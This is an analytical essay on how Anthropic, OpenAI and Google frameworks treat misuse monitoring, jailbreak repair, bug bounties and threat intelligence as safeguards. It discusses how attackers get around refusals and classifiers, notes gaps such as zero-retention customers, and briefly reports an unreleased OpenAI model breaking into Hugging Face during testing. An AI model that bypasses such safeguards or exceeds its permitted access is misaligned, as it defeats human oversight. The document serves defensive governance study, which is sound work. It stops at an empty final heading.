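# Threat intelligence and misuse monitoring as required safeguards in frontier AI safety frameworks

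## How misuse monitoring became part of AI safety frameworks

Misuse monitoring is an AI developer's effort to find people who are using its released model to cause harm. Threat intelligence, a term from computer security, is the part of that work that investigates who is misusing a model or planning to, how they do it, and what other tools they use. Online companies have long used both against spam, fraud and hacking. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also counted them among the protections a dangerous model needs. The developer must have both ready before release, although most of the work happens afterwards.

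The companies make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous model capabilities to the protections those capabilities require. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies include measures against misuse of released models, though only nine set capability thresholds.

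A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger protections. The one that matters most for this history is Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which a model reaches when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR quotes, also concerns help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Both companies are trying to measure uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with the model than without it, which is very little if the model only repeats what any textbook contains.

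Crossing a threshold does not by itself rule out release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model at the High level until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The threshold describes what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, so the safeguards have to be difficult to get past.

These protections fall into two groups. Deployment safeguards guard against misuse of a model that people can use, and security measures guard against theft of its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. The bioweapons example in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) shows why a developer needs both. If a model could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would have to make sure that no user could get that help, whether through refusals, restrictions or monitoring, and that nobody could steal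 the weights. A developer that could not prevent the misuse should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it should lock the weights down as far as possible and build no further models of that kind until its security improved.

Deployment safeguards depend on keeping a model's weights secure. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) argues for protecting weights because a developer cannot monitor or ban someone who runs stolen weights on their own machines. The same is true if the developer publishes the weights itself. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2020, when it began to offer its models through a hosted interface instead of releasing them openly. It said that hosting made it easier to respond to misuse and that it could adjust access if an application turned out to be harmful.

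### Prevention, detection and response

Prevention means stopping the model from giving harmful help, by refusing, blocking or withholding access. Detection means finding misuse during or after the exchange. Response means acting on that misuse, for example by repairing the safeguard, closing the account or calling the police.

Suppose a man with a biology degree decides to make a weapon from a pathogen and opens an account with an AI company. He first asks the model directly for instructions, but it declines because the developer has trained it to refuse such requests (refusal training). He then looks for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around this training. He will have many questions, so a jailbreak that works for only one is of limited use. He needs a universal jailbreak, which reliably gets past a model's protections across many harmful requests.

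A jailbreak that works on the main model may still fail, because it also has to get past a classifier guard, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs in real time and blocks harmful ones. The guard can cut off an answer while the main model is still writing it. Although the guard is strictly speaking a detector, it belongs under prevention because it acts before the user gets the help he wanted.

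If it does, he gets his answer, and prevention has failed for that exchange. The next safeguard is offline monitoring, a slower analysis of stored traffic that cannot block the exchange it examines. Because no user is waiting, the developer can analyse the traffic more carefully, and Anthropic reports that its offline monitors perform better than its real-time guards. But some customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. If the man is working through such a customer, there is no record of his exchange to analyse.

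When a monitor flags a user's account, a threat intelligence investigator can review the whole account. Five conversations that each pass for coursework may no longer look like it when read together, and the investigator may find that the same person holds other accounts. An outside researcher may independently discover the jailbreak that the user relied on and report it under a bug bounty, the developer's standing offer to pay for working jailbreaks. The developer then learns about the vulnerability, but not about the user who exploited it.

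Developers respond to both the jailbreak and the user. Rapid response means repairing safeguards soon after a new jailbreak is found, which blocks it for all users. In one method that Anthropic describes, the developer uses a language model to write many variations on the observed attack, then trains a classifier to block them, aiming to finish within days to weeks. Under account enforcement, the developer can warn, restrict or ban the user and refer the case to the authorities, though neither response can undo the user's exposure to information they have already read.

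Trusted access is for people like the vaccine researcher, whose questions look much like those of the man in the example. The developer checks who the researcher is and then lifts some of the blocks, usually while continuing to monitor. The vetting is also a preventive measure, because the man might try to pass as such a researcher.

Anthropic argues that responding to misuse after a model has given a harmful answer can still help prevent a catastrophe, because of how weapons are made. The biosecurity experts it consulted described processes that are slow, demanding and prone to failure, in which an AI model would help mostly through repeated exchanges over a long period. If they are right, a developer that quickly notices misuse and closes the gap in its safeguards can still deny the user most of the help needed. But Anthropic lists the length of access needed for uplift among its open uncertainties,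 and late detection would prevent very little harm if a single answer could provide the decisive help.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real case much like the invented one, in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them, partly because its members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's investigators found the activity, banned the accounts and passed information to outside partners. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, which it still had after the bans. These were conventional weapons, outside the CBRN threshold.

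### Two activities called threat intelligence

Anthropic has used the term "threat intelligence" for two different jobs. In Anthropic's May 2025 account of its new protections, the term refers to outside vendors monitoring public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, especially universal ones. On Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, it refers to a team that investigates people misusing Claude, identifies who is behind suspicious activity where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, and shares what it learns with governments and others. Both jobs appear in a single paragraph of Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which probably makes them easier to confuse.

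Watching forums is more like running a bug bounty than an investigation. It finds jailbreaks, which engineers use to repair classifiers, and it can find them before anybody has used them on the developer's service. An investigation builds a case about a person or group. It may involve no jailbreak at all, since a patient user can make considerable progress with requests that each look harmless. In early 2025, Anthropic described one such operation, a professional influence-for-hire service that used Claude to write content and to decide when its social media bots should comment on, like or share real people's posts. Searching black markets for jailbreaks would probably not have found it.

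The difference matters when judging whether a developer has met its own framework, because a company can list "threat intelligence" as a safeguard even if it only pays a vendor to scan forums or only examines its own users. The term fits the investigation of hostile users better, and a plain description such as "forum monitoring" is clearer for the other activity.

### From online platforms to safety frameworks

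Few of these tools were new. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws long before AI chatbots existed, and Anthropic modelled its bounty on that practice and ran the first version with HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Usage policies and account bans come from trust and safety, the departments that online platforms set up to deal with fraud and abuse. Staff from these fields brought the methods to AI companies. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, had earlier built the trust-and-safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and worked on threat intelligence at Google, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Jacob Klein*.

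AI companies were monitoring for misuse before any of them had a safety framework. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, its main language model at the time. OpenAI had prepared chiefly for political disinformation and malware, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, and it adjusted its detection accordingly. It had also just dropped the waiting list for access, replacing a preventive control with detection, because it had become more confident that it could detect misuse and respond to it. The risk was modest when spam was a typical harm, since finding a spammer a week late does little damage, but the frameworks had to consider the same trade-off for weapons.

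Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. At ASL-2, Anthropic (2023) committed to ordinary trust-and-safety work, including a classifier to identify harmful prompts and answers, alongside refusal training and a channel for reporting problems.

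Anthropic promised more for ASL-3. Before deployment, world-class experts would have to attack the safeguards (red-teaming) and fail to extract seriously useful help. Automated detection would back up the model's refusals, and either Anthropic or the customer would keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days in case of an emergency. Anthropic also promised to patch newly discovered jailbreaks promptly, and suggested aiming to do so within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. Because this target depends on how quickly harm could follow a jailbreak, the policy already contained, in outline, the case for late detection. A summary table in the same policy lists automated detection and maximum jailbreak response times under "misuse prevention", and has no separate heading for responding after prevention fails.

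OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a first version of its Preparedness Framework. Two months later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the company had closed accounts associated with hacking groups tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI made the announcement together with Microsoft, which released its own report the same day, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The two companies had found no significant attacks, and OpenAI judged that its models gave such groups only limited, incremental help. By the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was presenting this kind of work as part of how it managed catastrophic risk. It said its platform safety teams monitored use, took enforcement action and passed lessons back to its safety researchers.

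In October 2024, Anthropic published a rewritten policy and, alongside it, a non-binding plan for ASL-3 with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the exchange, and the detection and rapid repair of jailbreaks that got through. It put a system of this kind into operation in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the CBRN threshold, but it could no longer rule this out and activated the protections as a precaution.

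At first the classifier guards covered only biological weapons. The bug bounty and other red-teaming had already exposed a few potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had found remedies for these but did not claim that there would be no more. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, identify those that people found anyway, and use what it learned to improve the defences. Its framework required "defence in depth", a series of barriers each meant to catch what the last one missed. Anthropic listed four measures under that heading, in addition to the refusal training carried over from ASL-2: classifier guards, offline monitoring, the bug bounty and threat intelligence. Of these four, only the classifier guards could stop a harmful answer before the user read it.

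## What the frameworks and laws require

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections to meet a written standard that prescribed hardly any specific tools. The company had to show that its safeguards made the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", but it could choose how. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks are written in much the same way. The frameworks therefore seldom require a bug bounty or an investigations team. More often, the developer offers one as evidence that it has met a broader requirement, and in many cases it could offer something else. The frameworks are also company policies, so their "requirements" are rules the companies have set for themselves. Laws in California and the European Union have begun to change that, though partly through separate documents.

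### Anthropic's seven criteria

Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria to show that a model met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard:

1. Threat modelling: make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which someone could catastrophically misuse the model, and revise the map as necessary.
2. Defence in depth: build successive barriers against misuse. Refusal techniques with high overall recall, which together catch a large share of harmful requests, are one example.
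3. Red-teaming: demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools.
4. Rapid remediation: show that it will find and fix jailbreaks and other compromises before they meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause catastrophic harm.
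5. Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk, and define a process for reviewing its performance at reasonable intervals.
6. Trusted users: set criteria for giving some users a version with weaker safeguards, and demonstrate that other controls provide equivalent assurance.
7. Third-party environments: document how the model will meet the other criteria when it runs on a partner's systems, which may have different safeguards.

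The rapid remediation and monitoring criteria deal most directly with work after release, and neither sets a deadline. Anthropic has to fix a problem before the harm can occur, so its target of days to weeks could be fast enough for a slow weapons project but too slow for an attack that someone could carry out the same afternoon. The time before discovery also matters, since a jailbreak that goes unnoticed for six months may do most of its damage before repairs begin. To check the remediation criterion, a reviewer needs Anthropic's estimate of how long each threat takes to develop, but the company withholds the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts.

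Despite its name, the monitoring criterion concerns whether the safeguards as a whole are performing as expected, and it does not oblige the company to watch every user's traffic. Anthropic's examples are following the results of the jailbreak bounty, analysing past traffic, monitoring in the background and keeping the logs this work needs. The company must also commit to defining good performance in advance, which is the demanding part. Otherwise, it could decide after the fact that any number of newly discovered jailbreaks was acceptable. A developer with excellent traffic monitoring but no such standard would fail the criterion as written. Anthropic names offline monitoring, the bug bounty and threat intelligence as its three sources of evidence for this criterion, but its May 2025 account gives no figure for how many missed cases or successful jailbreaks would put the system outside the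 accepted range.

Red-teaming happens largely before release, but the standard for passing it can depend on how well a company detects misuse. Anthropic set no fixed pass mark, explaining that a principled one would depend partly on the quality of its monitoring and how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks. Good detection could therefore justify somewhat weaker prevention. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), however, the company decided in October 2024 that any generally available system must still pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, it would accept access controls combined with monitoring instead.

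Anthropic also published a table showing which measures it relied on for each criterion. The bug bounty is listed for four of the seven criteria (defence in depth, red-teaming, monitoring and third-party environments), more than any other measure. Threat intelligence is listed for three, but only as forum monitoring. For rapid remediation, Anthropic lists only its techniques for repairing classifiers, although the standard also mentions the ability to call in law enforcement. Nothing in the table covers investigating or banning hostile users. Anthropic does both, but an auditor using this table in 2025 could not have faulted the company if it had disbanded its investigations team.

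Anthropic uses the same classifier guards and access controls everywhere, including for models that run on partners' systems. Offline monitoring and jailbreak repair also cover every environment, with "some technical implementation differences" that Anthropic does not describe. A reviewer would want to know about these differences, because the would-be weapon maker from the earlier example can access the model through whichever environment Anthropic monitors least.

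The lower standard, ASL-2, is closer to a list of tasks. Besides the refusal training, automated detection and reporting channel it had promised in 2023, Anthropic had to publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limitations, and enforce a usage policy. It also had to filter the data that customers supply for fine-tuning (further training of the model for their own purposes) and offer a bounty for universal jailbreaks. ASL-3 also required Anthropic to show that such measures, taken together, would hold against a determined attacker, so a list of safeguards is not enough to determine whether a developer has met that standard.

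### From commitment to plan

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3 replaced the deployment standard with a table that lists capability thresholds, the company's own plan for each, and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, it explains that it changed this approach because the total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would determine the pace of development. Anthropic therefore commits only to what it expects to achieve alone, and says it cannot unconditionally promise to follow the industry recommendations.

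The threshold for help with known kinds of weapons is nearly the same as before, though it now covers only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It lists classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones, exemptions for trusted users, and red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to assess the threat of jailbreaks. The list omits offline monitoring and rapid repair, which were both part of the 2025 protections, but it is not exhaustive. Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics as long as the measures remain at least as robust. This sets a fairly firm minimum for the classifier guards, because a later version can be tested against the original, but the robustness of two threat intelligence programmes is much harder to compare.

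The industry recommendation for the same threshold gives developers more choice of safeguards. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on model behaviour "and/or" measures for quickly detecting and acting on usage policy violations, together with a strong case that jailbreaking cannot reliably and sustainably defeat them. Read literally, the "or" means a developer need not specially block dangerous answers if it quickly catches the people asking for them and they cannot easily avoid detection. The ASL-3 standard left much less room for this in a public release, because its red-teaming criterion was whether attackers could consistently get the information at all.

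Anthropic does not use this latitude in its own plan, which keeps the classifier guards. The wording matters more for other developers that adopt the recommendation, and as a sign of what Anthropic might consider adequate if it revised its plan.

Anthropic plans further safeguards at higher thresholds. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early. The industry recommendation is that even well-resourced teams should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. At the threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic plans to make its internal red team better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in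 its bug bounty programmes combined. None of the policy's four thresholds specifically covers cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google both include them in their frameworks. Anthropic therefore investigates hackers mainly under its usage policy, which is outside the framework.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes the safeguards on each model it covers and discusses how effective they are. It must then either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it, even temporary ones, and make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. For example, if the company suspended its bug bounty for two months, it could still comply by disclosing the gap in the next report. The goals in its separate Frontier Safety Roadmap are even less binding, as Anthropic describes them as public goals against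 which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

One advantage of the change is that the Risk Reports should reveal when a safeguard lapses. The 2025 standard contained a stricter promise but gave outsiders little regular information about whether Anthropic was keeping it. However, the change also weakens the limit on deployment. Before 2026, Anthropic had committed not to deploy a dangerous model unless its measures kept the risk acceptable. Now the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the analysis is adequate and how it affects deployment, and they may weigh the risks against the benefits.

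### OpenAI's three claims

OpenAI has kept the older structure, in which a dangerous capability triggers a condition on release. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a model that reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The High threshold for AI self-improvement requires only security controls. All of these thresholds concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

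Staff first identify the plausible ways a particular release could lead to that harm. For each, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the level of performance it must reach. The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with any notable limitations and an assessment of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. The company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

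A safeguards case against malicious users can rest on three claims. The robustness claim is that users cannot get the dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. The usage monitoring claim is that, although the model may sometimes help, monitors will stop or catch the users before their misuse reaches an unacceptable scale of harm. The trust-based access claim is that people with access will not use the model in a way that creates the risk. OpenAI requires "one or more" of these claims to sufficiently address every plausible known route to severe harm. Usage monitoring alone could therefore meet the requirement for a given route, much as quick detection could under Anthropic's recommendation, but this does not settle whether the argument would ever be sound for a biological weapon. The framework leaves each safeguards case to define the acceptable time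 frame and scale of harm.

An appendix gives examples of what could support each claim. For usage monitoring, OpenAI suggests using auxiliary models to look for harmful requests, harmful responses and suspicious patterns across many exchanges. OpenAI would block unsafe exchanges automatically where possible and send others to human reviewers. It also suggests giving human investigators more capacity and better tools, suspending or permanently banning users and organisations that break the rules, and expanding its channels to law enforcement. The examples for trust-based access include verifying identities, stopping banned users from opening new accounts at scale, and releasing a model gradually to wider groups while watching for abuse.

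OpenAI's scheme counts automatic blocking, a form of prevention, as usage monitoring. A safeguards case that relies on "usage monitoring" might therefore depend mostly on real-time blocking or mostly on people reading flagged conversations the next day, and a reviewer has to check the details to find out which.

The appendix is more useful on how to test these measures. For usage monitoring, OpenAI proposes red-teaming each detector and review process to measure its recall and its precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful). It would also compare human teams' response times with agreed targets and measure how long it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak. Red-teamers would test how many accounts they could open without being noticed. The robustness tests include jailbreak bounties and counts of the jailbreaks that monitoring found in earlier releases. OpenAI therefore treats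 bounties chiefly as a way to measure robustness, while Anthropic also counts them as a defence.

OpenAI warns against reading the appendix as a checklist, so leaving out a listed measure does not by itself show a breach of the framework. The framework more firmly requires OpenAI to set a performance threshold for each safeguard. An auditor could ask what recall the company required of its monitors, or how quickly it expected them to respond, and compare that with the result. After release, if OpenAI has reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it must check that evidence and review whether its safeguards are still sufficient.

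Much of OpenAI's threat intelligence work falls outside this structure. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it removed persuasion from the tracked risks because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would keep investigating influence operations under its other policies. Reports of banned propaganda accounts are not evidence that OpenAI has met the framework's requirements for biological or cyber misuse, though they may show that it has capable investigators.

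### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

Version 2 still appears to be the published framework, but OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported two immediate causes: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and the company's forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High.

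OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives little detail on safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold under the April 2025 framework. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The announcement also discusses the safeguards OpenAI considers necessary for such a model, so for now outsiders have to look for the Critical standard in announcements as well as in the framework.

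In late September, OpenAI proposed structured safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. The proposal concerns training runs and misaligned models more than hostile customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers the whole life of a model, including protection against misuse after public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, and all internal uses that involve tools.

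On misuse by customers, the paper gives outsiders a general statement of monitoring coverage, which the 2025 framework lacked, but the word "most" means that coverage is incomplete. The statement describes a practice that OpenAI could change without amending the framework. Some of the monitoring is also meant to catch misbehaving models rather than customers. Constantin describes a costly new system of this kind, which became mandatory for training the most capable models after the Hugging Face break-in. A company could have excellent monitoring of this kind and still miss a customer patiently assembling a weapon.

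### Google's mitigation process

Google DeepMind's approach is mostly procedural. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The misuse levels cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, adds a lower "tracked" level for CBRN weapons, where the harm could be significant without being severe. Reaching any of these levels starts the same process for external releases, with an additional step at the critical levels.

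The developers first assemble a set of safeguards. Google's list of what this "may include" covers nearly every measure in this field: safety training, monitoring and analysis, account moderation, finding and patching jailbreaks, verifying users, and bug bounties. The developers then test the safeguards, for example through red-teaming, and estimate the residual risk. In making that estimate, they can consider how well the safeguards work, how likely people are to get around them, how widely Google will release the model, and what rival models already offer. They keep adjusting the safeguards and updating the estimate until they have a version to submit.

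At a critical level, Google also requires a safety case, which it defines as an assessable argument showing how the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where an operator must use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to run. A safety case for a misuse risk might combine jailbreak test results with the limited scope of a release. Google's "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before the model is released. For small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, that body can accept the risk without the usual capability assessment.

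After release, Google conducts post-market monitoring, a term from product regulation for tracking how a product performs in use. Google may update its safeguards, risk estimate or safety case based on what it learns, including from incidents. The firmest duty in this part of the process is that the governance body must review any material change to a safety case. Google sets no interval for reviewing the monitoring results and no deadline for fixing a jailbreak, but it promises to review the framework and its own adherence to it at least once a year.

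Findings about past misuse also influence how strong safeguards must be. Google allows weaker mitigations if the record suggests that few people try to misuse models at a given capability level, and requires stronger ones if it suggests that many do. Threat intelligence therefore informs release decisions as well as the response to misuse after release. However, a company that monitors poorly will find few attempts, so before using a low count to justify lighter safeguards, it would need to know how many attempts its monitoring probably missed. Severe attacks are also rare, so a short record without any is weak evidence about their risk.

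### The measures side by side

The table lists the main duties and measures that continue after release. A "requirement" is a rule the company has set for itself, a "plan" is a measure it intends to maintain but may change, and an "example" is something it might use to meet a requirement.

| Measure | Framework | Threshold that triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing jailbreaks before they add meaningfully to catastrophic risk | Anthropic, ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical training | Requirement, until version 3 replaced it in February 2026 |
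| Reviewing performance against evidence specified in advance | Anthropic, ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | The same CBRN threshold | Requirement, until February 2026 |
| Bug bounties, and threat intelligence about jailbreaks | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Plan |
| Quickly detecting and acting on usage policy violations | Anthropic, version 3.4 | The same chemical and biological threshold | Recommendation to the industry, in addition to behaviour restrictions or in place of them |
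| Reporting noteworthy lapses and changes in safeguards | Anthropic, version 3.4 | None; applies to the safeguards described in a Risk Report | Requirement |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from malicious users | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity | Requirement |
| Traffic monitoring, human investigations, bans and referrals to police | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | The same High thresholds | Example |
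| Monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak patching, user verification and bug bounties | Google, version 3.1 | Tracked level for CBRN weapons, or a critical level for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Example |
| Internal review of material changes to a safety case | Google, version 3.1 | Any of the critical levels | Requirement |

Current frameworks mostly set requirements for risk levels, reviews and reports. Monitoring traffic, investigating users, paying people to report jailbreaks and banning accounts appear mainly as plans and examples. People who run these programmes therefore cannot count on the framework to protect their budgets, unless the company's safety case or Risk Report names the programme and relies on it.

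### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, have led developers to write additional documents. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both jurisdictions on 28 May 2026. The document is the company's official framework under the California law and serves as the public summary of a safety and security framework under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go further than the law.

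The two documents set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's legal document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The voluntary Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed a hundred people could therefore fall under the legal document but not be severe enough for the Preparedness Framework.

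The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, which OpenAI had dropped from its own framework. The company argues that monitoring after deployment may suit many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand. This is plausible, because a persuasive paragraph looks much the same whether a campaign volunteer or a foreign intelligence service wrote it. Investigators recognize an operation by the coordination of many accounts, which they can see only once it is under way. Of all the risks in these texts, manipulation is where a developer most openly relies on detection as the main safeguard. The reasoning does not extend to biological weapons, for which OpenAI uses capability tests and tiers that closely match its High and Critical thresholds.

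OpenAI says its monitoring uses techniques including threat intelligence after deployment, classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations to determine whether a model needs further safeguards. If the residual risk is too high, the company will not deploy the model without further measures to reduce it. When it accepts a risk, it records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. That record could help the people doing the monitoring. For example, if a justification assumes that nobody has a universal jailbreak, the discovery of one should reopen the decision.

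The rules on incidents are more definite. OpenAI maintains a response plan for AI safety incidents, which it may learn about from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge how serious an incident is, contain it, and establish its root cause, scope and impact. They then decide whether the law requires a report, and if so, the company sends one to the authorities within the legal deadline. OpenAI's internal definition of an incident is broader than the legal one, so some incidents will go through this process without being reported to a regulator. This may well happen when an investigator catches a dangerous user early.

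This affects which promises a regulator could enforce. To the extent that the law holds a developer to its published framework, it holds OpenAI to the document the company designated for that purpose, so a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework would be harder to enforce. The designated document commits OpenAI fairly clearly to withholding a model whose residual risk is too high, documenting its reasons for accepting a risk, and reporting the incidents that the law makes reportable. It is much vaguer about routine monitoring, for which it sets no minimum recall, staffing level or time to patch a jailbreak. A company could halve its team of investigators and still rely on "a variety of techniques". The EU's regulators may be better able than the public to judge these commitments, since the published text only summarizes the framework that the code calls for.

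Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments more separate. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's specific definitions and thresholds in separate compliance documents. Its plan to maintain the bug bounty and threat intelligence is therefore not made a legal duty by the policy itself. To determine whether California could act on a lapse, an auditor has to check whether the compliance framework repeats the commitment and how it is worded.

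## Deciding how much detection can replace prevention

OpenAI's framework allows a safeguards case based only on usage monitoring, and Anthropic would let the industry use quick detection instead of restrictions on the model. Neither company's wording makes clear when that would be safe.

Developers have a good reason to want to rely on detection instead of prevention, because blocking also stops legitimate uses. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the example of a filter against violent content, which may also stop a model from analysing or writing fiction that refers to violence. GovAI prefers measures that limit harm or respond to it wherever these are enough, but accepts broad limits on capabilities when the possible harm is severe. Anthropic launched Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, with almost all biology queries blocked, according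 to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A student or vaccine researcher loses a great deal under such a block, and much less if the company answers their questions and monitors for misuse.

### The argument for substitution

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published in January 2024 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the argument at length. It asks how a company could still offer a dangerous model to customers, given that users could jailbreak the models of the time into doing almost anything and a decade of research on resisting such attacks had made slow progress. It assumes that the likely bioterrorists are a small team without top experts, who would need the equivalent of many hours of advice. Getting that advice would probably take hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands, and the company would need to catch the team on only one of them.

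Redwood Research proposed removing biology data from the main model's training and offering biology through a separate service. Users would submit something like a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several AI monitors would check the traffic, some reading only the question, others only the answer or a reworded version, and human experts would read the most suspicious queries. The company would ban anyone who sought help with bioterrorism and refer them to the FBI. It would also ban anyone who tried to jailbreak the service. People usually find jailbreaks by trial and error, and under this rule they could lose their account after any failed attempt.

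The monitors could miss most harmful queries and still catch most users who need many of them. Suppose the experts can review only 0.1% of queries, and with that limit the system catches each harmful query 5% of the time. Redwood Research calculated that if a project takes 100 queries, the company has a 99.4% chance of catching the user before the last one.

Hosting also lets the company withdraw a model that people are clearly misusing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 revision, rates biological and cyber misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes for this reason, and because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be discovered before large-scale misuse happens.

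Redwood Research turned the same idea into a rule to answer the objection that if 200 people tried to build weapons, one of them might succeed by luck. At a 99.4% catch rate, the chance that at least one of the 200 succeeds is about 70%. Under the rule, an AI company would set a limit in advance, such as three open FBI investigations into attempted bioweapons. If investigations exceeded that limit, the company would shut down the service or make the monitoring much more reliable. This would work if the attempts came one after another and the early ones were discovered, but it would do little against many people who started in the same month.

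Whether small misuse comes before a catastrophe depends on the kind of harm. Investigators find plenty of small misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations in seven areas, including cyberattacks and biological misuse, that the company disrupted over about eight months. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argues that an attacker using chemical weapons would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and each would be an opportunity for detection. A pandemic, however, needs only one release, and Anthropic expects little early warning of a biological attack, which is a strong reason not to wait for a small one.

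### What the argument needs

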